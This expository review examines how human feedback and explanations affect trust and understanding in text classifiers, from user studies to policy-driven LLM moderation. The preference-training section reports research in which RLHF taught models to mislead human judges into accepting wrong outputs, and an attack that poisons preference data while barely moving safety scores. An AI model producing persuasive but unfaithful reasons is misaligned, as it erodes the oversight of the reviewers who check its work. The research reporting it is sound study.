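These measures can move in different directions. If a user of the hypothetical film-review classifier discovers that it counts "Spielberg" as praise, she understands it better but will probably trust it less, with good reason. Another user who tallies right and wrong labels over a hundred reviews could estimate the classifier's accuracy closely without knowing what caused any of the errors.

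A change in trust is also hard to judge by itself. If people trust a classifier less after giving feedback, they may abandon a useful tool or stop relying on a poor one. Researchers have to compare trust with how good the classifier is, and measure understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Kulesza and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of feedback. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied the two independently. Participants imagined they were sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. Half the participants saw three words highlighted in each message to explain its label. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels,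 and a third named three words the classifier should use and the sport each one indicated.

The researchers told participants who gave feedback that their feedback would update the classifier after the twentieth message. They ran the experiment once with a weak classifier, trained on 16 emails and 76.5% accurate, and once with a good one, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate. Each version had 180 participants, about 30 in each of the six groups. The table shows the share who agreed at least slightly that they would be frustrated using the classifier, and the share who agreed at least slightly that they would trust it.

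| Explanation | Feedback | Frustrated, weak classifier | Trusting, weak classifier | Trusting, good classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| None | Labels | 27% | 73% | 70% |
| None | Words | 23% | 77% | 63% |
| Highlights | None | 73% | 30% | 73% |
| Highlights | Labels | 62% | 38% | 77% |
| Highlights | Words | 48% | 45% | 83% |

With the weak classifier, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. But feedback didn't noticeably reduce the effect of explanations on frustration. Explanations raised the share of frustrated people by 23 percentage points without feedback, 35 with label feedback and 25 with word feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to frustrate people mainly by showing them faults they couldn't fix, in which case feedback should have removed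 much of the extra frustration. From participants' comments, they concluded that the main cause was the classifier's poor quality, which the explanations exposed.

The choice of highlights may have made this worse. The program highlighted the words whose probabilities differed most between the two sports, regardless of which sport it had predicted. A message labelled "hockey" could therefore have highlighted words that pointed to baseball, which look like bad reasons even when the label is correct.

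With the good classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. Trust depended on how the two were combined. It was highest among people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback, and significantly lower among those who had to suggest words without seeing explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may dislike giving detailed feedback when they don't know why the classifier needs it.

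Feedback raised trust in a classifier that was wrong about a quarter of the time, and one form of it lowered trust in a classifier that was wrong about one time in eighteen. Participants who gave feedback may have been rating the improved version they expected, which could explain why trust seems to have moved in the wrong direction. When the researchers applied the feedback after the study, the weak classifier's accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. The good classifier barely changed, reaching 95.1% and 95.8% respectively. People's feedback helped about as much whether or not they had seen explanations.

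The results for perceived accuracy are less clear. Smith-Renner and colleagues report that word feedback significantly lowered the weak classifier's perceived accuracy compared with no feedback, but their overview of the same results says that feedback made people think it was more accurate. Without highlights, 93% of participants agreed that the classifier could tell the two sports apart when there was word feedback, compared with 87% when there was no feedback. With highlights, the shares were 76% and 73%. People might have differed in how strongly they agreed or disagreed, which these shares don't show, but the finding is too uncertain to rely on.

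### Expecting a classifier to correct itself

People who suggested words also expected more improvement. With the weak classifier, 76% thought it would do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who corrected labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. Only the difference between suggesting words and giving no feedback was significant. With the good classifier, people who suggested words expected significantly more improvement than either other group.

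Nearly half of the participants who gave no feedback expected the weak classifier to improve, even though it had nothing to learn from. To check this, Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email that the classifier had already labelled wrongly and asked how it would label the same email now. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would get the email right, and only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

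This is a small simulation test, and about half of these participants failed it. Of those who had seen highlights, 43% wrongly expected a correction, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. With only 30 people in each group and one email per person, the difference could be due to chance. Of the participants who had given feedback, 82% expected a correction. The researchers had promised them an update, so this was a reasonable prediction and doesn't show how well these participants understood the classifier.

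Participants also said whether they understood how the model made decisions. With the weak classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected their answers. With the good one, about 95% of those who saw highlights agreed that they understood it, compared with 83% of those who didn't, a barely significant difference. Giving feedback had no measurable effect. Any added sense of understanding probably came from reading the explanations rather than responding to them.

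### Correcting boxes around faces

An experiment with photographs found that giving feedback reduced people's trust in a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces themselves, including 18 errors, and presented the boxes as a program's work. Half the participants only said whether each result was right. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds. A 45-second pause made the claim more believable.

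After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. Those who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates and trusted the system less (p < .01 for both). The researchers had expected people to rate a system more highly if it seemed to learn from them, so they made its accuracy rise from 70% to 90% for some participants, fall from 90% to 70% for others and stay at 80% for the rest. Correcting the boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy in all three cases.

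Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered errors more because they had to work on them, drawing a new box when the model got a photograph wrong but only clicking when it was right. They also consider a simpler explanation, that people found the extra work a nuisance.

The people who corrected boxes did more work than the others and also believed that the system was updating. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two differences by adding a group that corrected boxes without being promised an update and another that was promised an update but only judged the results. All 107 participants in this version saw a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%.

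Believing in the update did not significantly affect any measure. Correcting boxes led people to think the system had gotten worse, but it did not significantly affect trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance (reported as p = .050). The researchers write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That matches the 2020 results, but the new analysis supports it only weakly. The new experiment is also not an independent check, because it reuses the data from two of the earlier groups.

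### The same test with textbook passages

Honeycutt and colleagues then adapted the design for text. A naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into computer science and history. It listed the five words that contributed most to each decision and highlighted them in the passage. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was right on 80% of them in every round.

The researchers assigned participants to one of three levels of feedback:

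- People in the "no feedback" group reviewed the output and learned that their answers would go to researchers for quality control.
- People in the second group corrected wrong labels and rated the relevance of the five words. The researchers told them that the classifier would learn from this between rounds.
- People in the third group did the same and also edited the highlighted words, putting the most relevant ones at the top of a new list.

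No update took place in any group. The researchers ran the experiment with 144 online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. They repeated it with 94 computer science students and varied the order of the rounds.

| Measure | Effect of feedback level, online workers | Effect of feedback level, students | Change between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = .389) | Not significant (p = .422) | Rose in both experiments |
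| Rated relevance of the five words | Not significant (p = .619) | Not significant (p = .430) | Rose clearly only among students |
| Trust | Not significant (p = .431) | Not significant (p = .226) | Measured only at the end |

Giving feedback did not significantly affect what people believed about the classifier in either experiment. Their estimates of its accuracy rose over the rounds in every condition, including the one where they had not been told it would improve. In the photograph experiment with constant accuracy, estimates had fallen.

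An estimate can become more or less accurate as it rises. For this classifier, a change from 70% to 80% would have brought someone closer to the true figure, while a change from 80% to 90% would have taken them further from it. The researchers compared the estimates between rounds and between groups, but didn't test whether they moved closer to the true figure.

The groups did not differ significantly, but they were too small to rule out that feedback on text has a modest effect. In the 2020 photograph study, correcting boxes lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. With 48 online workers in each group, the text experiment would have missed a difference that large about four times in ten, and with about 31 students in each group, about six times in ten. These experiments do make a large effect unlikely.

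The "no feedback" group also judged whether every label was right and rated the same highlighted words. The comparison therefore shows what happens when people believe their answers will change the classifier, or when they also edit its words. It doesn't show what people learn from reviewing the classifier's decisions, because every group did that.

### Is subjective feedback the reason?

Honeycutt and colleagues argue that photographs and text gave different results because the feedback was objective for photographs but partly subjective for text. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box fixes an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the classifier their own judgment. This could also explain the rising estimates, if participants gradually accepted the classifier's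 word choices as sensible alternatives to their own.

The researchers support this account with earlier work on recommendation systems, where users often prefer to have some control. In one study they cite, users who could adjust the settings of a program that recommended academic papers found the same recommendations more relevant.

But the text experiments give a reason to doubt it. Only the choice of words was subjective, since the labels had right answers and the researchers used no ambiguous passages. People who corrected only labels were fixing objective errors, much as people had with the photographs, yet they didn't rate the classifier significantly lower than the "no feedback" group did. Correcting a label takes little effort, however, so this result fits the earlier suggestion that effort makes errors memorable.

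The two tasks also differed in where people put their effort. In the photograph task, people drew or deleted boxes only when the system was wrong, so all their extra work was on its errors. In the text task, they could edit the words of any passage, including the 80% that the classifier had labelled correctly. If people remember what they work on, editing text would draw less attention to errors than correcting boxes would, even if the choice of words were completely objective.

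Explanations may also have contributed. Everyone in the text experiments saw the words behind each decision, whereas a box around a face is part of the answer and doesn't explain it. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that they never varied subjectivity directly. A clearer test would give two groups the same passages, asking one to mark something with a right answer, such as every place name, and the other to mark the words it found most telling.

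Another problem is that participants may have noticed that the simulated update changed nothing. The researchers simulated it to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better classifier. They had altered the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. Someone who removed "hardware" from the list in the first round could have seen it return in the second. In a real system, the word might have disappeared, and the participant would have learned that their edits mattered. Participants in the photograph experiment who were promised an update were only mildly convinced that the system used their feedback correctly, giving that statement an average rating of 4.71 out of 7.

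None of the text experiments tested understanding. One of the three statements in the trust score was "It is easy to follow what the system does", which is closer to self-rated understanding than to trust. The researchers averaged it with two statements about reliability and competence, so a person who found the system easier to follow but less reliable could get the same score as before.

The altered words would have made a good test of whether editing improved participants' mental models. The researchers could have asked whether "hardware" made the classifier more likely to choose computer science or history. The obvious answer was wrong, so participants could not have relied on their own knowledge of the subject. If those who edited the words had answered correctly more often than those who only read them, this would have been direct evidence of an improvement.

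### People who use a classifier that others corrected

The people who give feedback are often not the ones who later depend on the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of doctors who help developers correct a classifier of medical records before anyone uses it. These doctors may learn what the classifier gets wrong and why. Colleagues who start using it a year later and auditors who have to check it have none of that experience, so their understanding can improve only if the corrections made the classifier easier to read or improved the explanations they see.

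Testing only the people who took part, as Kulesza and colleagues did, can't show whether others would benefit. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Selective Explanations*, where they compared people who gave input with people who saw only the results of someone else's input. They used LIME to explain the decisions of a version of BERT that classified film reviews with 85.2% accuracy. The input changed the explanations but not the classifier, so this wasn't human-in-the-loop design in the sense used here.

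The first experiment had 118 participants. Some of them went through ten reviews and either chose the words that mattered or said whether they agreed with LIME's choices. A small model used these answers to predict which words each participant would consider relevant. These participants then judged 20 new reviews with the classifier's help, and the program greyed out the words LIME had chosen that the model predicted they would consider irrelevant. A control group gave no input and saw all of LIME's highlights.

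The 161 people in the second experiment gave no input. Some saw ordinary highlights, and the others saw highlights filtered by the majority opinion of people who had judged LIME's words in the first experiment.

| Measure | People who gave input | People who saw highlights filtered by others' input |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | Higher than with full highlights | Higher than with full highlights |
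| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No significant difference |
| Perceived workload | Higher | No significant difference |

People who had given no input still felt that they understood the classifier better, so later users shared this benefit. Lai and colleagues attribute the higher usefulness ratings to participants being able to give input and have some control. That is plausible, but those participants had also practised on ten reviews and received personalised highlights, either of which could have made the help seem more useful.

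The filtered highlights also improved some decisions. When the researchers drew the reviews at random, people's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of the classifier's wrong labels they accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the fixed set of reviews from the first experiment, neither measure improved significantly. The researchers deliberately chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

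When the classifier's label was wrong, filtering raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label from 35.9% to 43.5%. So a participant could do better by counting the highlighted words, without learning anything about how the classifier worked.

Lai and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants to rate a single statement from 1 to 5, and these ratings could be misleading. The classifier labelled one favourable review negative, and LIME listed words such as "this" and "to" as evidence for that label. Some participants saw these words greyed out because people don't consider them relevant to a film's quality. But if LIME's list was correct, the classifier did use them. A participant who ignored the grey words would then have a simpler but less accurate idea of how it classified the review, and might well say she understood it better.

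Hiding the words that people would not expect a classifier to use would harm an auditor most, since she needs to find the reasons that no sensible person would give. Lai and colleagues recognise that hiding words makes an explanation less faithful, so they greyed the words out instead of removing them. For someone looking for faults, they also suggest using people's input to emphasise the unexpected words instead.

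## Human involvement when the classifier is a large language model

A large language model can sort texts into categories that someone describes in its instructions, without training on labelled examples of them. A person's main contribution is then a page or so of ordinary prose. People usually develop it in a loop:

1. Someone writes criteria for each category, often with a few examples.
2. The model receives the criteria and a text, and returns a label with stated reasons.
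3. People review some of the labels, especially disputed ones.
4. They revise the criteria and run the model again.

The revisions change the classifier as a whole, which consists of the model and its criteria, but not the model's weights.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built for this loop. OpenAI trained them to label content under whatever policy a developer supplies, and released the weights publicly. A conventional moderation classifier learns a policy only from thousands of posts that people labelled under it. A developer who changes the rules has to retrain that classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard she can edit the policy text instead.

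OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and short examples of borderline cases. It advises developers to avoid words like "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send unclear cases to a person. Developers can also ask the model for the numbers of the rules it applied and a one- or two-sentence rationale.

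Reviewers should probably judge a text before they look at the model's label. *From Automation to Collaboration* (Samu, Seum and Islam, 2026), a survey of human-in-the-loop methods, describes an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara in which a language model suggested labels to annotators. The suggestions made annotators more confident and their labels more alike, but didn't save time. F1 scores were higher on the labels annotators had reviewed with the model's help, which Samu and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions had swayed the annotators.

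### A moderation case through two revisions

An invented gardening forum begins with one rule:

*Remove posts in which members promote their own business.*

The owner of a plant nursery writes three posts. Post A answers a member who asked where to buy bare-root roses: "My nursery sells them for £12." Post B replies to the same question: "My nursery has 20% off garden furniture." Post C appears in a thread about leaf disease: "My nursery's roses never get ill."

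The model removes all three. The owner disputes the decision on post A, and the moderators agree with her because she was answering a question. They add an exception:

*Keep the post if someone in the thread has asked where to buy something.*

This saves post A, but it also saves post B, since someone in that thread did ask where to buy something. The moderators consider post B an advertisement, so they rewrite the exception:

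*Keep the post if it offers a product that someone in the thread has asked where to buy.*

The table shows the labels if the model follows each version to the letter.

| Post | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: roses, in reply to a question about roses | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| B: furniture, in reply to a question about roses | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| C: roses, in a thread about leaf disease | Remove | Remove | Remove |

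The nursery owner, or a moderator who joins a year later, can read the rule, see which post prompted each change, and work out what the rule implies for a new post. Someone who inherits a neural network that other people corrected has no comparable rule or record of changes to read.

However, neither document shows whether the model applied the criteria as written. Suppose it removes post B under the third version and explains that furniture doesn't answer a question about roses. That reason is correct under the rule, but the model may have removed the post because "20% off" is common in spam. The moderators can test this by changing the post to "My nursery has 20% off bare-root roses", which the third version allows. If the model removes that too, the discount probably affects its decisions more than the stated reason suggested.

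Moderators can also use the old versions to test the model. Post A's label should change at the first revision, and post B's at both. If post A gets the same label with and without the exception, the exception made no difference to that decision, even if the model cites it. Moderators can run these tests without asking the model for an explanation, but the results cover only the posts they try.

Criteria that are easy to read can also leave it unclear how to label a case. OpenAI's sample policy on spam gives each message one severity label for the spam it contains and another for any spam its writer is asking for. A request for a sales message with ten links gets 0 for content and 2 for the request. A request for help making a link look legitimate so that people will enter private credentials gets 4 for both, although it doesn't contain a fraudulent message either. A careful reader can notice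 this discrepancy and ask the policy's writer about it, but she can't tell from the policy how the model will label the next such request.

Refining the criteria doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them well. Samu and colleagues describe a study by Pangakis and Wolken in which people repeatedly refined instructions for GPT-4, now an old model, on 27 annotation tasks. Median F1 was 0.707, but precision or recall fell below 0.5 on nine tasks.

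### What OpenAI reports about the stated reasons

OpenAI's guide says gpt-oss-safeguard can reliably enforce a developer's standards and "tell you why it made the decision it made". But the *Technical Report* (2025) that OpenAI published with the models warns that the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens.

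A developer who reads the chain of thought can't assume that the rules in it came from her policy. Asking the model to cite rule numbers helps a little, because she can look them up and catch any rules it invented. But looking up a real rule won't show her whether the model based its decision on it.

The model writes the chain of thought before the label, so the chain of thought can influence the label. The guide advises developers to have the model decide first and then give a short rationale. A rationale written after the decision cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe the decision correctly. OpenAI also writes that the model reasons more carefully when a developer requires a rationale, but reports no measurements of this.

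The technical report measures how accurately the models label texts. In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model was right on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. A model can score this low even if it is usually right on each policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right on about 47% of the texts. On an older moderation dataset, both models had an F1 of 82.9%.

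These scores are little help in judging the model's reasons, since it can misread the policy and still choose the right label. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. A developer may therefore have to choose between criteria that everyone can read and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

### Comparing stated reasons with a transparent classifier

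Self-explanations are the reasons a language model gives for its own output. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought could justify a wrong answer without mentioning something that had biased it. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations often did not help people predict what a model would do with similar inputs. Patil (2025) cites both studies in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* but takes a different approach, using a linear classifier as an outside reference.

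Patil asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to classify texts from three datasets and explain each label. Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and calculated how much each word in a text contributed to a class:

contribution = TF-IDF value of the word in the text × weight of the word for the class

A word's TF-IDF value rises with the number of times it occurs in the text and falls with the number of documents that contain it. Patil took up to five words with the strongest positive contributions, which support the class, and up to five with the strongest negative contributions, which count against it, from every text and calculated the share that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The table gives the results with logistic regression as the reference.

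| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy | Supporting words mentioned, correct labels | Supporting words mentioned, wrong labels | Opposing words mentioned, correct labels | Opposing words mentioned, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of companies, films and other entities | 96.9% | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News articles | 84.7% | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 96.5% | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

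When the label was right, the explanation mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. The pattern held on all three datasets, with a second kind of linear classifier, and with three or seven words instead of five. Patil concludes that explanations are systematically related to predictive evidence in the text.

How much this means depends on which label a word is supposed to support or oppose, and the paper leaves that unclear. Its definitions refer to the language model's label in one place and the linear classifier's in another.

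For example, the Spielberg classifier labels "Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film" positive, with "Spielberg" and "lavish" supporting that label and "dull" opposing it. Suppose the reviewer did like the film, and a language model wrongly answers "negative", explaining that the reviewer called it dull. This explanation mentions every opposing word and no supporting ones when measured against the linear classifier's label, but the reverse when measured against the language model's own label.

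If Patil used the linear classifier's label, much of the pattern could arise because explanations support the labels they accompany. When the language model is wrong and the linear classifier is right, any sensible explanation of the wrong label will cite words that the linear classifier counts against its own answer. If Patil used the language model's label, the result is more interesting, because explanations of wrong labels would contain more evidence against those labels, which a reviewer might notice.

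On either reading, the comparison doesn't show what DeepSeek-R1 relied on, as Patil says. A further check suggests that the model usually didn't need the supporting words. Its accuracy on news articles was 84.8% when Patil deleted the strongest of these words, compared with 85.4% when random words were deleted. An explanation can therefore include words that are good evidence for a label but made little difference to the model's decision.

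### Comparing stated reasons with human rationales

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared self-explanations with the words that people marked. They have since revised the study with newer models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, lists it among the papers of 2026.

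The researchers used four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral. On the film reviews and news articles, each model first chose a label. If the label was right, the researchers asked the model to pick out the words that justified it. On the climate claims, the models marked the evidence before classifying the claim, as the annotators had done. The table shows how well the models' choices agreed with people's, measured by Cohen's kappa.

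| Task | Agreement across the four models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film-review sentences | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Signs of excessive overtime in news articles | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Signs of physical or sexual violence in news articles | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Signs of abusive working and living conditions in news articles | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Signs that an employer exploited a worker's vulnerability, in news articles | 0.12 to 0.17 |
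| Evidence for or against claims about climate change | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The models' reasons agreed most with people's on short sentences with obvious clues, which are the texts a reader least needs explained. Articles about overtime, for example, contain words like "hours", while the exploitation of someone's vulnerability may become clear only from the whole story. The low figures for climate claims partly reflect disagreement among the three annotators, whose agreement with one another was only 0.36.

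This agreement measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words in the film sentences and news articles and recorded how far the model's probability for the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. They compared the effects of masking words chosen by the model, by people, and by two post hoc methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers. Masking the words from the model's self-explanations caused the steepest fall over the first 5% to 10% of words masked.

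This seems to favour self-explanations over post hoc methods, but the comparison was uneven. A self-explanation is an unordered set of words, so the researchers needed an order in which to mask them. They repeatedly masked the one to three words whose removal lowered the probability most. They used this procedure, which queries the model at every step, for the self-explanations and the human rationales but not for the post hoc scores. When they masked the self-explanation words in random order, the early steep fall disappeared. The self-explanations therefore included influential words but didn't indicate which mattered most.

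The human rationales did nearly as well in some cases, which also limits what the test can show about a model's self-knowledge. The annotators had no access to the models and marked good evidence. A language model can choose words the same way, by rereading the text and finding evidence for the label it has just given. Its choices would pass the masking test whenever the good evidence is also what influenced the label.

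The post hoc methods highlighted quite different words. They often gave the highest scores to markers for the start of a text, and in news articles they gave high scores to names and labels such as "Reuters" and "CNN". Brandl and Eberle regard these as structural details rather than evidence. A moderator would find such a list less useful than a well-chosen quotation, but an auditor might want to know that the publisher's name had any influence at all, which a self-explanation is unlikely to mention.

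The researchers requested reasons only for correct answers on these texts, so the masking test leaves out wrong answers. These matter most in the moderation loop, where people review disputed labels because some are wrong. The reasons for a wrong label may also be less reliable than those for a right one.

### Preference training and convincing outputs

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two outputs, a second model learns to score the preferred one higher, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. This is human-in-the-loop design on a large scale. If people prefer clear explanations, it could make a model's reasons easier to follow, but it could also make them more convincing without making them more accurate.

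The usual scoring method applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores:

P(people prefer explanation 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Suppose a model labels the Spielberg sentence positive because of the director's name. One explanation cites "lavish" and the other cites "Spielberg". If 80% of the judges prefer the "lavish" explanation, the scoring model learns to score it about 1.39 higher, and training makes similar explanations more common. This calculation doesn't depend on which word determined the label. The judges can reward a faithful explanation only if they can recognise one, and they usually can't see what the model relied on.

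In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. Participants had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's output on a question-answering or programming task was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that participants accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for question answering and 18 for programming.

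This is direct evidence that preference training can make outputs harder to judge, but it may not apply to text classifiers. A moderator can read a short post in a few seconds and compare it with a written rule, which is much less work than checking an answer about a long passage or a program. The risk is probably greater when the text is a contract or a medical record, because a hurried reviewer may read the model's reasons instead of the document.

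The studies of human feedback in Samu and colleagues' survey neither support nor contradict this result. Samani and colleagues (2025) used preference training in a system for explainable detection of sexism, but the survey reports only its F1 score. He and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed *Chat-CBM*, let a model consult experts while in use, and measured accuracy and handling time. Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can change a model's behaviour by corrupting its preference data, while barely changing its safety scores. This shows a risk of relying on scores, but the attack was deliberate, whereas the models in Wen's experiment became misleading through ordinary training.

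OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, for matching experts' judgments on labelling tasks. It did not directly optimize the released models' chain of thought, so training did not reward their reasoning for pleasing a reader. OpenAI writes that rewarding correct judgments taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment. This may well be true, but the model would receive the same reward for a correct label if it had found a shortcut instead of following the policy.

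### What recent studies measure

Samu and colleagues reviewed work from 2021 to 2026 and listed interpretability and explainability among the topics that could qualify a study for inclusion. They mainly report accuracy, F1, agreement between annotators, cost and time. The studies of auditing and security also measure safety and robustness, such as how often an attack succeeds or how far a safety filter's performance drops in other languages. F1 for unsafe content fell by over 30% on texts that weren't in English in one benchmark covering Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

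For studies that concern interpretability, the survey usually reports performance figures. Bakhteev and colleagues (2025) combined active learning with interpretable models to sort parliamentary documents, and the survey reports high recall and less annotation time. Asiri and colleagues (2024) built a phishing detector that learns from users' feedback. The survey reports "modest transparency gains" for it, but the measurements listed are accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.80, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the detector better. The original papers may contain measurements that the survey leaves out.

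A study by Kang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing what people gain from seeing how a process works. Participants inspected texts that a program had generated by altering existing ones, and an interface showed them how each text had been changed. With it, they found three to four times as many correct texts, but their labels were not significantly more accurate. Samu and colleagues conclude that the interface improved confidence and efficiency more than correctness.

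Wang, Choi and colleagues called for rigorous user studies in their 2021 survey. Five years later, Samu and colleagues still describe human-in-the-loop systems as "supporting interpretability and usability", and still list the shortage of user studies as a reason nobody knows how well the systems work in practice.
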